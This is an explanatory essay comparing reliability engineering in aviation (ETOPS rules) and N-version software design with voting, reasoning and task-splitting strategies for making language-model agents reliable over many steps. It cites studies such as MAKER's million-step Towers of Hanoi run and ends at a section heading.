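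The FAA measures engine reliability by how often crews have to shut an engine down in flight. For diversions of up to 120 minutes, its *Appendix K* requires a rate of no more than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over twelve months and the world fleet. The specific combination of aircraft and engine must normally have at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. Experience with another aircraft can replace some of those hours, but most of the evidence must come from the new one. An owner who switches an agent to a new model similarly needs evidence from that model, because it may fail on steps that the old one handled well.

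For 180 minutes, the required rate was 0.02, and by the early 2000s the fleet was achieving 0.01, according to Defense Daily. The Boeing 777 had by then received selective approval for 207 minutes. If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing both on an eight-hour flight is the chance of a first shutdown multiplied by the chance of a second during the diversion:

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Longest diversion | Flights per double shutdown, if independent |
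|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 120 minutes | 12 million |
| 0.02 | 180 minutes | 52 million |
| 0.01 | 180 minutes | 210 million |

Cutting the shutdown rate by a factor of 2.5 would have allowed diversions about six times as long at the same risk. The FAA allowed them to be only 1.5 times as long, so most of the improvement went toward reducing risk.

The table leaves out causes that stop every engine. Running out of fuel stops all the engines, whether there are two or four, a mechanic can make the same mistake on each one, and a flock of birds can hit several at once. Suppose one shutdown in 100 had a cause that also stopped the other engine. At a rate of 0.01, both would then stop about once in 625,000 flights, more than 300 times as often as in the table. Neither adding engines nor using engines that break down less often by themselves would prevent most of these failures.

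The rules therefore cover more than engines. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) treated fuel exhaustion, maintenance, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure as separate risks. It also applied many of the rules to passenger aircraft with three or four engines, although those aircraft were exempt from the maintenance requirements (AeroSavvy, 2015).

Supporters of twin-engine aircraft argued that twins were safer on remote routes than aircraft with more engines. AOPA's *Turbine Pilot* lists their reasons, including better engines, extra backup for other systems, special maintenance and the lower accident rates of newer twins. The accident rates are weak evidence about the effect of the number of engines, since newer aircraft differ in many other ways.

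### Language models that make fewer errors

An agent's owner can apply much of the same routine. The owner usually can't repair the model, but can usually fix the prompt, the tools and the documents the model reads. Replacing the model can improve the component further, though the research on this is mixed.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested how well models carry out a plan when they need no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that gave every word a number. On each turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Five of the seven models in the main test were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant failure rate of 1% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones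 that did equally well on the first turn.

The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of their own earlier errors. To separate this from the effect of a longer record, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The largest models lost almost no accuracy when a long record was correct, but errors in it still made them less accurate.

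Errors already in an agent's record make further errors more likely. This matters in jobs where the agent could still recover from an early error. It hardly matters if one wrong step ruins the job, because the job has already failed by the time the effect starts. Copies that continue from the same faulty record also share a cause of failure. Asking the models to check their own answers reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

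Reasoning also lengthened the tasks that models could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not add up more than six numbers with 80% accuracy, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. The leading models of 2025 differed widely on this test. The last two columns below are what the measured lengths would imply if each addition failed at the same rate:

| Model | Longest sum with 80% success | Nines per addition | Longest sum with 99% success |
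|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 numbers | 4.0 | 98 numbers |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 3.3 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 3.2 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 2.7 | 5 |

By this estimate, GPT-5 almost met the target of 100 steps with 99% success, without any votes or checks. But each step was a lookup and an addition, which an ordinary program can do almost perfectly, and the 99% figures are extrapolations. The study also found that models were much more accurate at lookups alone or additions alone than at the two combined, so simplifying the steps is one way to run the component below its limits.

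The same paper cites an estimate of progress on more realistic work by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. In early 2025, METR found that the length of software tasks that leading models completed half the time was doubling every seven months, or growing tenfold in just under two years. If failure rates were constant within a task, which Ord and others now doubt, the reliability of each step would improve by about one nine every two years.

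### Accuracy and consistency across model generations

An average success rate cannot show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or different ones on each run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because of errors in the tasks or their answer keys.

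They measure a model's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeds, and average this over tasks. A task that the model always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes half the time scores 0.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Rabanser and colleagues score reliability by combining consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. This score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Consistency stayed low even for the newest models, which often failed tasks they had passed on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

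The newest models estimated their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Most models also coped well when the researchers made a fifth of the tool calls fail. Many did worse when the researchers merely reworded an instruction, though the newest ones had improved modestly.

A model can have a high success rate and still score low on consistency. One that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest has perfect consistency and 50% accuracy. One that passes every task 90% of the time scores only 0.64 for consistency, but most owners would prefer it. A new model can also lose consistency by sometimes solving tasks that its predecessor always failed. Newer models may therefore fail less often than older ones despite the slow progress in consistency, but a higher average still leaves an owner unsure whether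 a particular job will work tomorrow. At 90% per run, a task succeeds five times in a row only 59% of the time.

By running each test step several times, the owner can see which failures are systematic and which are random enough for a vote or a second try to help. Systematic failures need a change to the prompt, the tools, the step or the model. Repeated runs can also show whether a new model has reduced both kinds of failure.

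## Several versions or one better one at equal cost

Running a step three times triples what the agent's owner pays for it. The owner could instead spend that money on one call to a more expensive model, or on one call that reasons for longer. Similarly, a software buyer can pay three teams to each write a version of the same program, or pay one team to work three times as long on a single version.

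The more often the copies fail together, the less a single component has to improve to match them. In the running example, a single call at triple the price would have to fail about 34 times less often than an ordinary call to match a vote among three independent calls. If the three calls share a common shock with r = 0.1, it would have to fail only eight times less often.

### Making versions fail differently

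In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all versions come from the same process and tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that come from different methods, such as different programming languages or algorithms. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), which is the proportion of programs written by that method that fail on input x. As Littlewood and colleagues explain in their 2001 review, if one version comes from each method, then

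P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The first term is the rate at which both versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of the agent's steps involve numbers and half involve text. Method A fails on 0.2% of the number steps and 1.8% of the text steps, and method B does the reverse, so each fails on 1% of all steps. One version from each method would fail together on 0.36 steps in 10,000, compared with 1 if their failures were independent and 1.64 for two versions from the same method. But the advantage over independence disappears if nine steps in ten are easy for both methods and all the failures fall on the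 rest, because the joint rate then rises to 3.6 in 10,000.

Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between methods in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. They found a negative correlation in an experiment with deliberately seeded errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment rather contrived. Nobody starting a real project could justify assuming a negative correlation.

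The formula also applies to systems in which one working version is enough. With a majority vote, versions that use different methods can even fail more often than copies of a single version. Suppose dates, currencies and names each come up in one step in 200. Version A always gets dates and currencies wrong, version B currencies and names, and version C names and dates. Each version fails on 1% of steps, but two of the three fail on each of these steps, so the vote fails on 1.5%, compared with 1% for three copies of version A.

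Littlewood and Strigini (2000) reviewed the many ways designers can make versions differ in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, written for the British nuclear industry. They considered keeping the teams separate the most basic measure. They also broadly agreed with the common view that differences in high-level design are more valuable than differences in coding, because developers already have effective defences against coding errors. On this view, the most valuable measure is functional diversity, in which the versions do the same job in different ways and from different inputs. For example, an aircraft can estimate its altitude with instruments that work on different physical principles.

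The evidence for any particular measure is thin. In *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky (1999) point out that managers have little except intuition to guide them. An experiment can show that a measure helped with one program, but not that it will help with the next. Combining two measures that each work alone may also bring no further benefit.

When two versions are built with different methods, one method is probably worse. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, analyse when using both still makes sense. Suppose method A produces a faulty program 10% of the time and method B 40% of the time, but nobody knows which is better. If the teams work independently, using each method once gives a 4% chance that both versions contain faults. Choosing a method at random for each version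 gives 6.25%. Using B twice would give 16% and using A twice 1%, so a manager who knows A is this much better should probably use it for both.

### Mistakes in the shared specification

Separate teams usually work from the same specification, and its mistakes can end up in every version. Bishop describes an extreme case, the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), in which he took part. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple reactor protection system, which shuts down a nuclear reactor when conditions become unsafe. The programmers were experienced and the quality control was good. All the faults found by running the three programs against each other came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements, not from design or coding.

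The teams had filled the gaps in different ways, so five of the faults appeared in only one version, and the other two could outvote it. Two more faults each appeared in two of the three versions, which could outvote the third.

Specification faults also tend to survive longer than design and coding faults. In another reactor-protection experiment that Bishop reviews, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Better procedures can help. In the experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, a coordinator sent every correction to the specification to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it, and no specification faults remained after acceptance testing.

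Having several versions makes testing cheaper, which offsets some of their cost. Testers can run the versions on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement, without working out the right answers in advance. In a rerun of PODS, comparing versions exposed 31 of 33 faults. It also revealed that the supposedly perfect final programs shared a fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test. But comparing versions won't expose a requirement that is clear and wrong, since every team will implement it the same way.

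### Does the advantage grow as programs improve?

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, used existing data, including Knight and Leveson's, to argue that voting among three ordinary programs improves reliability more than putting the same effort into one state-of-the-art program. He argued this even though he accepted that versions fail together more often than independence predicts. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as buyers demanded higher reliability.

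Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked that last step against two sets of data. They first took Knight and Leveson's 27 missile programs and removed the worst ones, one after another, to imitate a better development process. Each time they compared the average program with the average group of three. They then did the same comparison for the 20 programs of the NASA-led experiment, which testers had run under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. The table gives a selection of their results, in failures per million inputs:

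| Programs | Single version | Vote among three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, all 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| Missile, without the worst 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 times |
| Missile, without the worst 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 times |
| Missile, without the worst 15 | 17 | 0.2 | 92 times |
| NASA, condition with most failures | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |
| NASA, second most | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
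| NASA, third most | 472 | 140 | 3.4 times |
| NASA, fewest | 38 | 18 | 2.1 times |

The missile programs support Hatton, although the trend is uneven and the largest ratios are based on very few failed votes. In the NASA data, voting generally helped less when the programs were more reliable. These data are not ideal either, because the conditions changed while the programs stayed the same. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. They conclude that the advantage can increase or decrease, and that it is very difficult to predict which. This undermines Hatton's general claim without showing that one version is better.

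An example shows how both trends can arise. Suppose each of three versions of a program fails on 1% of inputs, with all three failing together on 0.1% and each failing independently on the other 0.9%. A majority vote then fails on about 0.12%, roughly an eighth as often as a single version. If better testing cuts the independent failures to 0.1%, a single version fails on 0.2% and the vote on 0.1%, so voting halves the failures. If the developers instead remove nine tenths of the shared failures, a single version still fails on 0.91%, but the vote fails on 0.034%, about 27 times less often.

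Popov and colleagues also point out that two ratios from their experiment can't both stay constant as programs become more reliable. When they paired missile programs from the two universities, both programs in a pair failed together 64 times less often than a single program failed, and 30 times more often than independence predicted. If developers made each program 100 times more reliable, applying the first ratio would give one joint failure in ten million inputs, while applying the second would give one in a billion.

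The benefit also depends on how long the system must run. Choosing a pair of programs instead of one cut the risk of failure 64-fold for a single input, tenfold over 10,000 inputs, and only 3.5-fold over an unlimited number. With unlimited inputs, the risk is the chance of choosing a program or pair that fails on any input, which was 78% for single programs and 22% for pairs. A buyer who can't tolerate any failure in a system's lifetime should therefore look at the chance of getting a pair with no joint failures, since an average over all pairs can be misleading.

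Bishop compares the options by their chances of producing fault-free programs. If each of three teams has a 90% chance of writing a fault-free program, the chance that at least two succeed is 97.2%. A single version is better if spending the same money on one team would raise its chance above 97.2%. This comparison can underestimate the reliability of voting, because two faulty programs don't necessarily fail on the same inputs.

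### Dividing a fixed budget

Sha (2001) studied how the reliability of software depends on its complexity and on the resources available to develop it. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, gives the model as

R = e^(−kCt/E).

R is the probability that the program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the development effort and k is a constant. Doubling the effort halves the failure rate, much as doubling the number of test steps halved the limit on remaining faults. If three teams split the same effort equally to write three versions, each version fails three times as often.

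An exercise in the slides compares spending the whole budget on one program with splitting it among three teams that each write their own. The single program fails once in ten years on average and has a 90.5% chance of lasting a year. Each of the three programs has a 74.1% chance, and a vote among them has an 83.3% chance even if they fail independently. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, reports that Sha almost always favors one version, even when faults are uncorrelated.

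The formula favours one version less strongly than that. For missions shorter than about five months, the three versions are more reliable. Over one month, the single program fails 0.83% of the time and the vote 0.18%. The single program and the vote are equally reliable when each has about a 4.4% chance of failing, and safety-critical systems have to be far more reliable than that. Shared failure helps the single version more. Under a common shock, the vote's failure rate can't fall below r times that of one cheaper version, and a cheaper version fails at about three times the rate of the well-funded one. If r is above one third, the single version is more reliable however short the mission.

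Sha proposed a different use of redundancy, backing up a complex program with a simple one that provides only the essential service. Power steering works like this. It makes steering easier, but if it loses power the driver can still steer through a mechanical link.

In the slides' example, the backup has a tenth of the main program's complexity. If each gets half of the budget, the main program has an 18.1% chance of failing over a year and the backup has a 2.0% chance. The chance that both fail is then 0.36%, compared with 9.5% for the main program alone with the whole budget. This assumes that the two fail independently and that something reliably detects the first failure. The owner also has to accept the backup's basic service more often, because the main program received less effort.

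Detecting the failure is easiest when checking an answer takes less work than producing it. In an example from the University of Illinois slides, a student knows how to write a slow sorting program but has only an even chance of writing a fast one correctly. The student can run the fast program, check that the result is in order, and use the slow program if it isn't. Pike points out that checking only the order would miss lost or altered items.

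### What Airbus and Boeing duplicate

Airbus and Boeing take different sides in the software dispute, but both equip their airliners with redundant flight computers and use different types of processor to protect against design faults in the chips.

On the A320, A330 and A340, Airbus also uses different programs. Bishop explains that the computers work in pairs, with one monitoring the other. If the two disagree by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down, and another pair with a different mix of software takes over. Airbus has also used different methods to produce the programs, with an automatic code generator for one version and conventional programming for another.

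Boeing decided against using different programs for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it objected that separate versions would have required restricting communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. All the faults in PODS came from the requirements, which supports Boeing's concern.

We can't tell from service records which manufacturer was right. By 2001 nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in any of the systems that used diverse programs. However, Airbus's certification did not depend on the diversity, and very reliable programs produce too few failures to show how much the second version contributed. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that there is not enough public evidence to say whether the developers would have achieved more by putting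 the same effort into other methods.

### Many samples or longer thinking

With the same amount of computation, the owner of a language-model agent can sample N answers and take the majority, or let one call think N times as long. Anchan and Sen (2026) compare the two mathematically in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. They assume that each step has its own failure rate and that, given this rate, the samples fail independently, as versions do in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

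As N grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the shared-failure floor, F. The single call's failure rate approaches what Anchan and Sen call the thinking floor, the error that remains after unlimited thinking. With a large enough budget, the method with the lower floor is therefore better. If the floors are equal, the better method depends on the budget.

A sample's failure rate p and the correlation r between two samples don't determine F, but they do limit it. A given correlation allows only a certain amount of variation in difficulty between steps, and so only a certain share of steps on which most samples fail. If p is below one half, then

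F ≤ r p(1 − p) / [r p(1 − p) + (½ − p)²].

Anchan and Sen work through a case with a failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12. Under a common shock, the floor for many samples is 0.12 × 5.5%, or about 0.7%. Under any dependence that fits their assumption, it is at most 3.1%. In the worst case, slightly more than half of the samples fail on 3.1% of the steps, and about 4% of them fail on the rest. If the thinking floor is above 3.1%, many samples are better than long thinking whatever the pattern of dependence. If the thinking floor is lower, the owner has to know more about how the samples fail together.

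They also work through an example in which an ordinary call fails 16.1% of the time and the thinking floor is 8%. Under a common shock, the two floors are equal at a correlation of about 0.5. Voting did better at correlations of 0 and 0.2 and worse at 0.5 and 0.8, at every sample count they tried from 3 to 201. These numbers are all illustrative, and Anchan and Sen did not measure a thinking floor for any real model.

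For the running example, with a 1% failure rate and a correlation of 0.1, the upper limit on F is 0.41%. The owner needs 0.01%, so a correlation of 0.1 doesn't guarantee that voting will be good enough. The correlation would have to be below about 0.0024.

### Fresh contexts and lost information

Another way to use computation is to divide a long job among several agents. An agent that does the whole job in one conversation works from a record that keeps growing, which may make the agent less accurate. A new agent that starts from a short summary avoids this problem, but the summary may leave out something it needs. Anchan and Sen call the first problem the attention tax and the second the handoff tax.

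Suppose each step adds k tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), each extra token raises the failure rate by λ, and each handoff adds about h to the chance of failure. On a long job, the best number of steps per agent is then about

√(2h/(λk)).

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger. Each transaction adds 400 tokens to the record. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, but if one agent handles them all, its failure rate rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. If a handoff reduces accuracy by about 2%, one agent does better than a new agent for each transaction on ledgers of up to 21 transactions. On long ledgers, it is best to start a new agent every four or five transactions. If accuracy did not fall as the record grew, handoffs would only lose information, and one agent would always be at least as good.

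A pilot tested how context length affected the failure rate of one small model, gpt-oss-20b. The model received 100 arithmetic word problems, each twice at each of five context lengths, with irrelevant prose as padding. An instruction at the top asked for the answer on a separate line in a fixed format. Under strict grading, which required both the right number and this line, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at about 100 tokens to 29.5% at 63,000.

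The share of wrong numbers hardly changed, from 5.5% at the shortest length to 6% at the longest, but the model followed the answer format less often. At 63,000 tokens it left out the answer line in 51 of 200 responses, and 47 of those still had the right number. Repeating the instruction next to the question might therefore fix most of these failures at lower cost than extra agents or votes, though Anchan and Sen did not test this.

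Context length did much more damage when the model needed the earlier material. In their main experiment, the same model kept a running balance for ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and some transactions referred to amounts several steps back. The single agent's failure rate rose from 2.7% per transaction below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. Anchan and Sen compared it with a chain of agents that each handled five transactions and passed on a short note. They used the single agent's failure rates and a separate test of handoffs to predict how often each arrangement would succeed on 100 ledgers of each length:

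| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain of agents, predicted | Chain of agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Success here means that the agents handled every transaction other than percentage fees correctly and that every note carried the balance forward. Anchan and Sen left out the fees because one wrong balance makes all later fees wrong. When they judged only whether the final balance was right, the chain still did better at every length.

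The prediction for the single agent is a weak test because the failure rates came from the same runs. The prediction for the chain is a better test because the chain's results were not used in the calculation. But Anchan and Sen finalized the details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete. Their estimate of the penalty for a handoff is also very imprecise, at 0.036 with an interval that includes zero. In their model, the chain starts to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions, which is shorter than any ledger they tested.

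The comparison was roughly fair on compute. Both arrangements had the same limit on thinking per transaction. On the shortest ledgers, the chain generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes. On the longest ledgers, they generated about the same number, and the chain read a tenth as much text.

Dividing the work does not make up for a weak component. The chain's agents still failed on more than 3% of transactions, so even the better arrangement rarely finished a long ledger correctly. Anchan and Sen also cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues of a task with long tables of prices. When an expert divided the work, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, at a cost 16% higher than voting among its samples. The same division raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6.

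Handoffs must also be very reliable. If the agent in the running example starts afresh at every step, its 99 handoffs must together fail less than 1% of the time, even if every step is perfect. Each handoff can lose something essential only about once in 10,000 times. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this loss in their million-step puzzle by passing on the exact position of every disk, but few office jobs have a state that an agent can describe so completely.

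### A rule for choosing

A single component's floor is the failure rate at which more thinking, testing or development stops helping. Voting also has a floor, which comes from shared failures. The owner should start by comparing the two floors with each other and with the target. If a floor is above the target, no amount of spending on that route will be enough. Under a common shock with r = 0.1, for example, the agent's votes can't reach the target, so the owner has to remove shared causes of failure or find a better component.

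If both floors are below the target, the better option is the one that meets the target at lower cost. Suppose the owner has cut r to 0.5%, which gives voting a floor of 0.005%, and that longer thinking has a floor of 0.002%. Three copies would fail 0.035% of the time and five would fail 0.006%, so voting needs five copies to meet the 0.01% target, at five times the price of one call. If each doubling of thinking halves the error above the floor, a single call would need about 125 times as much thinking to meet the target, despite its lower floor. If each doubling cuts that error tenfold, the single call would need only about 4.3 times as much thinking and would be slightly cheaper than voting.

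## Voting among language-model samples

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google proposed a simple way to use this variation, called self-consistency. The model works through a question several times, and the user keeps the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The method raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on a set of school arithmetic problems and by 12.2 points on a set of algebra questions, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026).

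For any one question, the model gives each possible answer with some fixed probability, and a large vote returns the most probable one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong ones. A single call is usually wrong, but in a large vote the right answer, at 40%, easily beats each wrong one, at 10%. Now suppose the model has learned something false and gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A large vote then almost always returns that answer. Changing the random seed, the number that sets the model's random choices, can undo a slip but can't change what the model has learned.

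In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Depending on the model, the most common answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the problems. When it was wrong, it made up 65% to 87% of the wrong responses, so more samples would hardly have helped. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, doesn't help much either. In a separate test on yes-or-no questions, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer among 25 samples in only 2.9% of cases.

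### A vote at every step

The strongest evidence for voting is still the million-step run that Meyerson and colleagues published in November 2025. Their system, MAKER, makes a new model call for every step. Each prompt contains only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position, which MAKER puts in the next prompt.

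MAKER doesn't fix the number of votes in advance. It keeps sampling a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, a rule the paper calls first-to-ahead-by-k voting. To see how reliable this is, suppose a call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, which is the worst case for the vote. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, with a wrong votes and a + k right ones. Its probability is p^(a + k) (1 − p)^a. Swapping right and wrong throughout turns it into a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^a (1 − p)^(a + k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever the value of a. The same ratio must therefore hold for the totals, which gives

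P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At a 1% error rate, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a right decision by 99, which is almost two nines. The rule is also economical, because most steps finish after k calls and only disputed ones need more. For the running example, with independent calls:

| Voting rule | Average calls per step | Failure per step | Success of the 100-step job |
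|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 1% | 36.6% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 0.03% | 97.1% |
| Lead of two | 2.04 | 0.01% | 98.98% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| Lead of three | 3.06 | 0.0001% | 99.99% |

A lead of two votes narrowly misses the 99% target and costs about twice as much as a single call. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the job. At this error rate, a job about a hundred times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

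This depends on voting often. If each agent did 1,000 steps before a vote, with a 1% error rate per step, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be free of errors, and the system would still have to run all the others.

Finally, MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again. In early tests, Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model tends to write long, circular replies, and that a badly formatted answer is often wrong. In the main run, roughly 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with on the order of one in 1,000 shorter replies.

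Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it did reduce the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there should have been no more than one or two such steps in the whole run. There were many more when the researchers allowed long replies and used a lenient program that repaired formatting mistakes. An engineer who repairs malformed output to save money may therefore be accepting the errors that voting handles worst.

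### The million-step run

Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER made all of them correctly using a voting lead of three and gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, cites tests by Apple in which single reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

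Three was the smallest lead likely to work. With a step error of exactly one in 1,000, the formula gives a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake at k = 2 and 99.9% at k = 3. With a step error of 1%, the chance is about 34% at k = 3 and 99% at k = 4. One more nine of reliability in each step therefore saves one vote per step, or about a quarter of the calls.

The run used at least three calls per step, for a total of over 3.1 million. Before starting, the researchers estimated each model's error rate on a sample of steps and projected the cost of the whole job from it. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors of the models they compared, but gpt-4.1-mini was by far the cheapest of the proprietary models and saved thousands of dollars. The more expensive reasoning models they considered would have cost more with a single call per step than gpt-4.1-mini did with voting, even if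 they had never made a mistake.

In a trial before the main run, gpt-4.1-mini attempted the same 10,000 steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. This is only weak evidence that the errors were independent. With an error rate around one in 1,000, each attempt would contain only about ten errors, so even if a tenth of errors recurred, about a third of such trials would show no overlap. The double errors in the main run show that some steps were much harder than others.

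The hardest step was 10,241, which took 18 votes. Disk 2 was on top of one peg, but some calls read the list of disks from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top one, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These calls wrote disk 13 in two different places in the new list, so their votes were split between two wrong answers and the right answer won. When the researchers drew more samples afterwards, the right answer's lead kept growing. They found no apparent reason why a few steps had such high error rates. In a long job, a single step on which the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one is enough to ruin the result.

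### What the agents did not have to work out

Cognizant describes MAKER's achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan." MAKER's designers divided the job into steps beforehand and put the full strategy into every prompt: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't move that disk. Each step also had one right answer, in a form that a program could compare character by character. Most jobs lack these three features.

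Meyerson and colleagues reply to two criticisms of the task, one of which is that a short program can solve the puzzle. They agree, but say that they wanted to study how far a system of language models can scale, and that a puzzle with known answers and adjustable length is ideal for this. That is a good defence of the experiment, but an owner whose steps are this regular should simply write the program.

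The other criticism is that the test is too strict, since many real jobs survive a few errors. They answer that some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any, and that allowing no errors forces researchers to deal with rare kinds of failure they might otherwise overlook. The strange behaviour of step 10,241 supports the second point, because a test that allowed one error in 1,000 steps would never have drawn attention to it.

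Meyerson and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which agents had to work out for themselves the steps for multiplying large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the pieces were simple enough to solve. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication still has a single right answer, which makes results easy to compare. The researchers expect planning and other open-ended work to be harder, because some of the uncertainty at each step may be impossible to remove.

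### Different models, same mistakes

Asking several models instead of one can correct a model's errors only if the models make different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

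On the first leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, as did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair with no publicly known connection, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

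These figures measure how wrong votes gather on one option, not how often two models fail on the same question. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since some wrong options would look plausible to anybody. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong, which may explain part of the high agreement among accurate models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, without internet access. A majority vote of the models was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with an average of about 74.6% for the individual models, and it beat 11 of the 15. But the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% alone. Someone who had measured the models first could have used only that one and got better results with a fifteenth of the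 calls.

The 15 models tended to make the same mistakes. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which models were right. No model answered the other five questions correctly, and some of these were unfair. One required a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and another concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

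Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested voting among samples of one model and among different models. They asked five open models, from small to fairly large, yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered each question 25 times, so the combined vote had 125 answers. They also tried giving more weight to confident answers, and choosing whichever answer was more popular than the models had predicted. None of these methods consistently beat a single sample. On questions about the future, all of them did about as well as guessing.

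The individual results vary more than this suggests. On factual questions, voting raised the accuracy of the small model gpt-oss-20b from 74% to 80%, while the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 80% with or without a vote. Most of the tests had only 100 questions, and one had 35, so each voted score is uncertain by several percentage points and the study could easily have missed a small gain. The 35 questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept questions that leading models had answered incorrectly, so a vote among models is bound to look bad on them.

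One of their experiments suggests that models share guessing habits as well as facts. The researchers showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no basis for choosing, yet the choices of some pairs of models had a correlation of up to 0.35. Models from different companies can apparently share these habits, so using several suppliers doesn't guarantee independent guesses.

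### Questions that every model gets wrong

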